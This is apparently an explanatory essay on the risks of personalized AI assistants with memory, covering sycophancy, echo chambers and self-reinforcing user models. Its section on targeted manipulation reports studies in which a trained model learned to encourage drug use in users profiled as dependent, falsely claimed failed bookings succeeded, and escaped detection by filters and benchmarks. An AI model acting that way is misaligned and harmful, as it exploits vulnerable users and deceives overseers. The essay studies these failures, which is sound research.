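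The drawback of general caution is that it treats all memories alike. A memory system could separate facts from beliefs and record who said what. It would store Marta's savings as a fact and her forecast as a belief that the assistant disputed. Bensal and colleagues recommend keeping both positions this way but did not test it. Mao and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which the user told the agent to treat every note as unverified. This reduced reliance on saved claims more than correcting the notes did, but an assistant that doubts every note might also doubt one about a nut allergy. Labels would avoid that mistake only if the system sorted statements correctly, which is difficult when a remark like "I work best under pressure" could be either a fact or a belief.

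Users can help by correcting themselves early. In MIST, an admission of error worked well because it came before the system extracted any memories. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the user retracted the claim after the agent had saved it, and the agent's reliance on the claim fell by less than three points. Asking the agent to edit the saved note reduced reliance by about six points.

Jain and colleagues suggest that an assistant could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without the user's information. This would require a second answer to each request, and a difference between the two would not show which is better. If only the personalized answer tells Marta that she could survive a slow first year, the reason might be her savings or her enthusiasm. To find out which, the system would have to remove signs of her enthusiasm from the record, keep her finances and answer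 again.

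## Models that learn which users can be manipulated

OpenAI began to withdraw the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users so widely. A model that misled only a few of its users would be much harder to catch. In targeted manipulation, a model wins approval by exploiting the weaknesses of susceptible users and behaves well with everyone else. An ordinary sycophantic assistant would tell almost any aspiring café owner that their plan is promising, whereas one that manipulates selectively would assess most plans honestly and praise Marta's only because her record suggests she will reward praise.

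Nobody has to intend this. It can result from training a model on approval when the model can tell users apart.

### Why targeting pays

Suppose honest replies get an average approval of 0.6 from every user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Manipulative replies get 0.95 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and 0.2 from the rest.

| What the model does | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
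| Stays honest with everyone | 0.95 × 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.215 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.607 |

Susceptible users give the same 0.6 as everyone else when replies aren't manipulative. A model therefore does best by staying honest unless it can tell users apart, in which case it does best by manipulating the susceptible 2%. Doing so raises the average by only 0.007, but every susceptible user then gets manipulative replies.

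In practice a model can only guess who is susceptible. If $q$ is the probability that a particular user is, manipulation pays when

$$0.95q + 0.2(1-q) > 0.6$$

or when $q$ is above about 53%. To get there from 2%, the model needs evidence that is 56 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A single remark is rarely that telling. But three independent clues that are each four times as common would be enough, because together they count for 64, and a memory profile can hold many such clues.

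### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this behavior. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by language models, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need preference comparisons.

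The experiments used four settings. In the first, the assistant acts as a therapist for people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or violence. In the second, it makes bookings with a tool that always fails, and the user can't see the error. In the third, it advises people who are undecided about a risky activity, and in the fourth, it answers political questions.

At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded harmful behavior. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged destructive habits and the adviser left out the risks. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The political assistant agreed with even the most extreme views.

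Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded responsible advice. Notes labeled "AI Memory" listed each user's job, history and character traits. The traits of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and continued to give the others responsible advice.

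One test used two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family, it praised his progress and offered to look for other ways to cope. This model came from a training run in which 10% of users were susceptible, and the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit.

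### The cues that memory supplies

Models can also learn to target susceptible users by a trait that doesn't look like a weakness. In another experiment, half of the users were susceptible, and their notes differed from the others' only in favorite color. The model learned to manipulate users who liked red and treat those who liked blue properly. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because it was initially more careful with users described as gullible.

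The model could also identify susceptible users without any memory notes. It did so easily when their opening messages made the difference obvious. When the difference was subtle, it struggled after one message but could tell users apart after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how the conversation developed and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of conversations with susceptible users became harmful, as did 20% of those with other users.

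Memory makes targeting easier because the model has cues about the user before the conversation starts. Feedback from users also makes it easier. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. When users rate their own conversations, the input describes the same person who gives the reward, so the model can learn which kinds of users reward which responses. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse if each user has a separately trained adapter.

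Gârbacea argues for learning individual preferences but concedes that once a model has learned someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities, it could work out which arguments and framings that person is least able to resist.

### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

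The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all. The reviewer often missed this, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions were to treat hiding an error as deception.

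### Why averages miss the harm

A company that tested the selective model from the worked example would see approval rise from 0.6 to 0.607 and might count the change as an improvement. Even if every susceptible user later regretted the advice and gave it a zero, the average would fall only to 0.588. Reading a sample of conversations is not much more reliable, because a sample of 100 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including no susceptible person.

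Standard benchmarks also failed to detect the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, presumably because the questions lacked the cues that set off the behavior. Safety training improved some scores without removing the harm. Williams and colleagues conclude that the developer needs to inspect the model's outputs on the kind of conversations used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

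A more promising check is to compare replies to people who differ in only one respect. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, with 15 models acting as customer service assistants. The manipulation came from a company's hidden instruction, not from training on feedback. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

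The researchers paired each customer with a control who wrote the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured targeting as

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's stated situation to push the option. A positive $\tau$ means that the hidden goal increases exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the controls.

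Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. With an openly worded instruction, $\tau$ in the nine open models was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than their controls. These models had no special training in targeting, so feedback training might only need to reward something many models can already do.

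Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize exploitative replies. The best reached 83% accuracy when it could read both the customer's message and the reply, compared with at most 62% for general-purpose models acting as judges. This classifier missed more cases among vulnerable customers than among controls, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies use similar words. Classifiers also did worse on a type of vulnerability they had not seen in training, which would be a serious problem if the cue were as arbitrary as a favorite color.

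### How far the result carries over

The most obvious objection to the experiments is that Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users themselves. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risky action had a good experience and rated the assistant higher. The researchers accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users reward harmful answers.

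There is some evidence that real users give positive feedback to potentially harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings can therefore miss harm that users don't recognize. The study does not show that Claude treated vulnerable people differently, or that users gave a thumbs-up because of the harmful part of a conversation.

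Simulated users could bias the results in either direction. They may reward flattery too readily, as the overly agreeable ones in Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggest, but they also don't reproduce the escalation seen with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. But those evaluators were judging factual and coding answers, and the models weren't targeting vulnerable people.

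Another objection is that Llama 3 8B is small and old. The harmful behavior also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Larger models should be better at noticing cues, but they may also have stronger safety training. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that size and age alone don't determine how a model behaves. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while the newest Gemini model they tested targeted money worries more than the open models did, with a $\tau$ of 21.6 points.

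The worked example also oversimplifies by treating susceptibility as a fixed trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's responses to manipulation depended on the framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If susceptibility varies with the situation, an old memory profile predicts it less reliably. But then many more than 2% of people may be susceptible at some point, and recent messages about a breakup or a lost job could reveal when.

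### Which products meet the conditions

Training can give a model an incentive to manipulate susceptible users when the company trains on users' own approval, some users approve of harmful answers, the model's input contains cues about which users those are, and no other part of the training outweighs the approval. Memory alone does not create this incentive, because storing notes about a user doesn't train the model.

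OpenAI met at least some of these conditions when it trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term reactions. It later added that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not report whether some groups of users fared worse than others.

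Meta has described how it trains on user approval in more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of Meta AI would mark a reply with a heart. The model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, which may contain many cues about the user, though the paper does not mention a stored profile. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users.

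The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. This version also learned to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for a version with less weight on hearts. The reward model tended to penalize justified refusals, so the separate safety reward had to counteract it. Han and colleagues compared results by type of use, which would not show whether the model treated two people who made the same request differently.

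Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so a small group of enthusiastic users could strongly influence training. If the susceptible 2% were ten times as likely as other users to leave feedback, they would supply about 17% of it.

Training for helpfulness and safety weakens the incentive to manipulate users but may not remove it. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard Anthropic reward model on 360 invented conversations designed to draw out answers that take over the user's judgment. Picking the answer the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not much change how often such answers appeared.

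Training on users' ratings with their memory profiles in the input is the combination to watch for. RLHI comes close because it trains a model with a persona in its input, but it filters the feedback and relies on other reward models. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when people later regret an answer. It would help less with the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who acted on false beliefs, because most of them still held those beliefs afterwards.

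## Answers that repeat the user's own worldview

An assistant can distort what people believe without manipulating anyone. If it answers every question from the user's own point of view, the user can become more certain than the evidence justifies, even if each answer is accurate.

Researchers had similar worries about earlier technologies. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions like their own, such as a social media feed full of like-minded friends. A filter bubble, a term coined by the writer Eli Pariser, forms when an algorithm decides what each person sees based on their past behavior. Selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with what one already thinks, contributes to both. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) acknowledges that some researchers believe selective exposure online is less common than the theory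 suggests. An assistant could combine the effects of an echo chamber and a filter bubble, because the user chooses the question and the model determines what goes into the answer.

The argument that personalized assistants create echo chambers has four steps: the assistant infers what a person believes; it presents information to match; the person takes the answers as confirmation and becomes more confident; and people who started with different views grow further apart. There is good evidence that assistants can infer views and match them, and some evidence that this raises confidence. The evidence that people grow further apart is weak, and the largest experiment on the question found the opposite.

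### Inferring views and matching them

Assistants can often work out a user's politics, though they make plenty of mistakes. Jain and colleagues linked perspective sycophancy to accurate guesses about a student's views. In their study, GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

Models also change their stance when told the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked models about contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the answers on a five-point political scale. Answers to users described as liberal and users described as conservative differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for open models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

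An assistant can match a user's political views without any memory system, because the wording of a question also reveals those views. When the researchers replaced "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants" in a question, or made similar substitutions on other topics, the answers differed by 0.74 points on average. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng et al., 2026) found that some models respond more to an opinion the user states, while others respond more to a description of the user's political group. A model whose answers don't change when a user argues might therefore still adapt to a memory profile.

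Assistants do not always match the user's views, however. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested systems from six developers in 7,500 scripted conversations. The user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with every user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept to their position with every user. All six readily adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could mirror users but held back on some political subjects.

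### Why agreement is not evidence

Suppose Lena thinks there is a 60% chance that bus lanes help local shops. Suppose also that a study has a 70% chance of finding a benefit if there is one, and a 30% chance if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds she should assign to her belief $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

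Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If someone picks three independent studies at random and all three find a benefit, the last fraction is (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. Her odds rise to about 19, which is a probability of 95%.

Now suppose the assistant uses Lena's opinion to find studies that agree with her. With several dozen to choose from, it will almost certainly find three that report a benefit, whether or not bus lanes help. The last fraction is then about 1, so Lena should stay at 60%. If she doesn't notice the selection, she will treat the three studies as a random sample and move to 95%. Her neighbor Tom, who starts at 40%, gets three studies that found no benefit and drops to 5%. Although everything they read was true, the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 90.

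Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, people see some initial evidence $d_0$ and each settles on a hypothesis, with more plausible hypotheses chosen more often. An assistant then gives each person a new example $d_1$ that fits that person's hypothesis, and the person takes it for independent evidence. Averaged over everyone,

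$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

for any hypothesis $h$. The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, but someone who keeps receiving examples that fit the same guess becomes more and more certain of it. This doesn't require any wishful thinking. People only have to believe that the examples come from the world and not from their own guess.

### Does confidence actually rise?

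Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they could revise their guess and their confidence in it.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
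|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped five times as many people find the rule, and made the others rightly doubt their guesses. The comparison is imperfect because 16% of the people who got random sequences left before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses were confirmed. The task was also an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and Batista and Griffiths say the effect on political beliefs could be weaker or stronger.

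In an older experiment with a more political focus, Sharma, Liao and Xiao had over 200 people research subjects such as student debt with a search chatbot based on GPT-4. Some used a neutral version, and others used one biased toward or against their existing view. With the version that agreed with them, 42.9% of people's queries sought support for their own side, compared with 15.6% with the neutral version. A chatbot that agrees can lead people to ask narrower questions, which makes the next answer more one-sided. Attitudes also became slightly more extreme with the agreeing version, but the difference from the neutral one fell just short of statistical significance.

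*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect on political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed did the reverse. The effect came mainly from one-sided facts, as in Lena's case, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. But the researchers had instructed the sycophantic chatbots to behave that way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on attitudes.

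People are also bad at noticing when the selection favors them. Rathje and colleagues found that participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Participants in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment could tell when the search chatbot disagreed with them, but did not rate the version that agreed with them as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

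### Whether people grow apart

The strongest evidence against the echo-chamber argument comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market or judging a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided on their own.

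The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, people converged less, but still did not end up further apart than those without a chatbot.

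One explanation is that users expect an assistant to flatter them and discount its answers accordingly. If Lena assumed that any assistant would find three studies on her side, she would ignore their number and focus on the rest of the answer. People who seldom used AI converged less, which fits this explanation. The chatbot also supplied facts that people hadn't considered, and it made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the chatbot's choice of examples was the only new information, so a biased choice could do more damage.

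This is reassuring about ordinary advice, but most people have no long-held opinion on how to divide money in an experiment. A short chat about an unfamiliar task is also weak evidence about the effect of asking political questions for months to an assistant that remembers the answers. In April 2026, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news.

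People's views could also diverge if they choose different assistants. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers.

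If each model learns from its own users, the models may come to give different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each model they tested on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other from one that was 90% Republicans. Depending on the model, the two copies then disagreed on 12% to 41% of new questions that divide the parties. In a smaller test, pooling the feedback cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

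Personalization could relieve this pressure by letting one model serve both groups, but the division would then appear in that model's answers. When Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on feedback labeled with the user's party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions. The answers of a small Qwen model trained the same way hardly varied by party. The feedback was simulated, so the results show that training could have this effect, but not that it has happened in commercial assistants.

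### Changing minds and confirming them

Experiments on persuasion are often cited as evidence that personalized AI has little influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to models that tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Models given information about the person, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it and their party, were only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. However, *Tailored to you* describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

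*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert influence in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 people used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

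Much of the difference arose because the assistant rarely discussed basic income. It brought up the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When the subject did come up, the assistant usually spent only a sentence or two on it. People still rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns, but neither experiment tested an echo chamber. Persuasion experiments measure whether people move toward a position they didn't hold. An assistant that confirms people's views may leave their positions unchanged but make them more certain, or less curious about the alternatives. Someone who already "strongly agrees" with a policy can't move higher on the usual scale. Such an assistant also doesn't have to steer the conversation, because the user raises the subject,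 and users are less likely to object to a bias they share.

Political conversations are rare, which also limits echo chambers. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But people also often discuss their beliefs about their health, colleagues and business plans with assistants. A better test would randomly assign users to have memory on or off for several months, then measure how certain they are and how well they can explain the opposing view.

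### When the user asks for a political slant

Some users ask for answers from a particular standpoint. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should have a middle-of-the-road stance by default, but "you should be able to push it pretty far". CJR reports that his examples were a user who wants it to be "super woke" and one who wants it to be conservative.

There is a good case for letting assistants answer from a user's own worldview. People choose newspapers with a known slant, and someone preparing for a debate may need the best arguments for one side. An assistant that refuses to discuss abortion from any standpoint is not much help. If Lena asks for the case for bus lanes, she knows the assistant chose evidence that supports them, so three favorable studies shouldn't mislead her.

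A permanent setting is riskier than a single request. Lena might choose a political standpoint in January and forget about it by June, when she asks what she thinks is a factual question. She then doesn't notice that the answer is selective, even though she once asked for that. A reminder of the setting might help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they learned beforehand that a chatbot intended to persuade them. However, people may be less wary of a chatbot that agrees with them.

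A political label also leads the assistant to guess at views the user hasn't stated. Timoneda found that Grok extended its accommodation from abortion to gun control, which the user had not mentioned. ChatGPT made similar guesses about the two invented Americans who wanted to improve their country. Such guesses can be wrong, because many people who call themselves conservative disagree with other conservatives on some issue.

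A reasonable compromise is to follow Gârbacea's rule that facts should not vary between users, but let the user's standpoint affect which values and arguments the assistant emphasizes. A conservative and a progressive who ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment should get the same estimates, with the same uncertainty, but they could get different arguments about whether the policy is worthwhile. Selective arguments can also mislead, so the assistant should say when an answer is one-sided and mention the strongest evidence against it. This will annoy some users, especially those who turned on the setting to avoid opposing views.

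## When a user model fixes people to their past preferences

Lena's political setting stays in force until she changes it. A preference an assistant has inferred can last just as long, because the assistant's behavior determines what evidence it gets. It estimates what a user likes, answers accordingly, and updates its estimate from the reaction, but it never observes how the user would have reacted to a different answer. A user model is self-reinforcing when it shapes what a person sees and is then updated from their reactions, so that its errors and outdated estimates persist.

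### How an early mistake survives

Suppose Nadia would approve of 80% of gentle answers and 60% of blunt ones. Her new assistant tries each style once, then always uses the one with the higher average approval. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that she dislikes the first gentle answer, perhaps because it contains a mistake, and likes the first blunt one. Gentle answers then have an average of 0, and the average for blunt answers will always be higher because it includes one approval, so the assistant gives Nadia only blunt answers from then on. After 100 sessions, it has a good estimate of how often she likes blunt answers, but its estimate for gentle ones is still based on a single reaction.

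*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar loop in stored text. A simulated user mentions that their work shifts change, and the assistant records it. In a later session the assistant treats this as given, the user agrees and adds a detail, and the assistant records the fact again. If the original note were slightly wrong and the user went along with it, the second entry would look like new evidence. An error can also persist without entering memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can shape the user's next question, which leads to another answer with the same false premise.

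A user model can keep a wrong inference even after later evidence contradicts it. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 started with three facts about an invented person and inferred over 120 attributes in eight rounds of conversation. One was an "urban professional lifestyle", which it kept even after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. None of the 12 models tested retracted an inference because a later message contradicted it. The pilot used only two invented people, though, and the models were instructed to keep earlier attributes.

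### How fast to forget

A correct estimate of someone's preferences becomes wrong when those preferences change. Suppose Victor approves of blunt answers for 40 sessions in a row and then comes to dislike them. The assistant scores each session 1 if he approves and 0 if he doesn't, and it stays blunt until the plain average of all the scores falls below one half. After $n$ sessions he dislikes, the average is $40/(40+n)$, so Victor has to sit through 41 of them before the assistant changes, and more if he has used it for longer.

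The assistant could instead give more weight to recent sessions:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,x$$

Here $m$ is the estimate and $x$ is the latest score. Victor's estimate starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value with each contrary session, so it falls below one half after 7 sessions ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$).

Faster forgetting causes more errors for people whose preferences are stable. Suppose Carol approves of blunt answers in 70% of sessions, depending on her mood and the subject, and that rate never changes. If she disapproves in a few sessions in a row, a fast-moving average can fall below one half, and the assistant then wrongly infers that she prefers gentle answers. The last column shows how likely the assistant's estimate of her approval rate is to be below one half at any given time, if it keeps seeing her reactions to blunt answers.

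| Share of the old estimate kept | Contrary sessions before Victor's estimate changes | Chance that Carol's estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 41 | 0.2% (after 40 sessions) |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 11% |

Even rare errors could do lasting harm if we keep 0.95, which otherwise looks like a good compromise here. Once Carol's estimate drops below one half, the assistant switches to gentle answers and gets no more reactions to blunt ones, so one bad week could leave her with gentle answers permanently.

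Most people seem closer to Carol than to Victor. Kirk and colleagues report that nearly all the *PRISM-X* participants still stood by their descriptions of an ideal assistant after about 22 months. Large shifts were also fairly rare in the *HorizonBench* study of planned life events, but smaller ones were common. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from three points to two, the share of events that changed several preferences rose to 45.7%, though some of that is probably noise in how people use a rating scale.

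*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used simulated conversations to measure how often a memory misses genuine changes in a user's preferences and how often it accepts false ones, such as those suggested by sarcasm or typos. A memory that favored recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes but also accepted 41.2% of false ones. For a fixed summary of the user, the figures were 62.8% and 25.4%.

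### Missed changes

A user model can hold people to their past preferences by failing to detect a change in what they want, by narrowing what they see, or by changing their preferences. Better detection would help Victor, but it would do little for someone who never sees an option they would like, and it could make matters worse if the assistant itself caused the change it detects.

Victor's average moves a little with each contrary session, but language models that read a user's history don't reliably adjust even that much. In most of the *HorizonBench* histories, the new preference appeared more often than the old one, though Li and colleagues found that this did not consistently make models more accurate. In two of the three sets of histories, models were more accurate when the old preference appeared more often.

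Searching the history doesn't solve the problem either. A keyword search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion, for example, shares few words with a later request for advice. For one user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), retrieval by similarity also did worse than a summary that a model kept up to date.

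### Narrower answers

An assistant can also narrow a person's options even when its information about them is accurate. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measures this with a test called PRISK. The researchers gave 13 models a user profile, up to three memories from past conversations, both, or neither. The profile had ten attributes, such as age, job, health and a stated preference.

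To measure narrowing, they asked 100 open-ended advice questions on behalf of 50 different people. For each question they pooled the options from all the answers, usually about 20, and marked the ones that would be useful to each person. The score is

$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of options useful to this person and $C$ is the set the model recommended. A judge model also scored answers for irrelevant personal details and for sycophancy. The table shows averages over the 13 models on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

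| Measure | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful options included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Freedom from irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile caused most of the problems. With a profile, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics, which is harmless but pointless. The sycophancy is more serious. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, the slant also reversed in 94.8% of the responses they checked.

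Narrowing often followed stereotypes. When users asked how to earn extra income, models steered those aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward selling crafts. They tended not to suggest consulting to people in poor health. These users wouldn't know which options were missing, and if they picked from the ones they got, the assistant could take their choices as confirmation that it had understood them.

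Many people would rather have five good ideas than twenty, so a shorter list isn't always worse. The measure partly accounts for this by counting only options that would be useful to the person, and human annotators agreed with about 84% of the judgments about which those were. A bigger limitation is that PRISK tests single answers with invented memories, so it shows how much one answer can leave out but not how a person's options develop over months of use.

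*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the longer process for services that recommend content such as videos or news. The simulated user sees five items at a time. Clicking an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring an item lowers it. With every recommendation strategy except random selection, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same few items. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them by experiment. More accurate personalization therefore doesn't prevent this narrowing and may speed it up.

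The result depends on the assumption that exposure increases interest, but real people also get bored. People narrow their own exposure too. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' choices contributed more to political echo chambers than the algorithm did.

### When the assistant changes the preference

In that simulation, the system changes the very interests it is trying to satisfy. Most methods for training assistants assume this doesn't happen and treat preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption and describe the problem as

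$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible situations, $A$ is the set of actions the assistant can take, and $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. $R_\theta$ scores each action as someone in state of mind $\theta$ would. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, so the assistant's actions can change the person who judges them.

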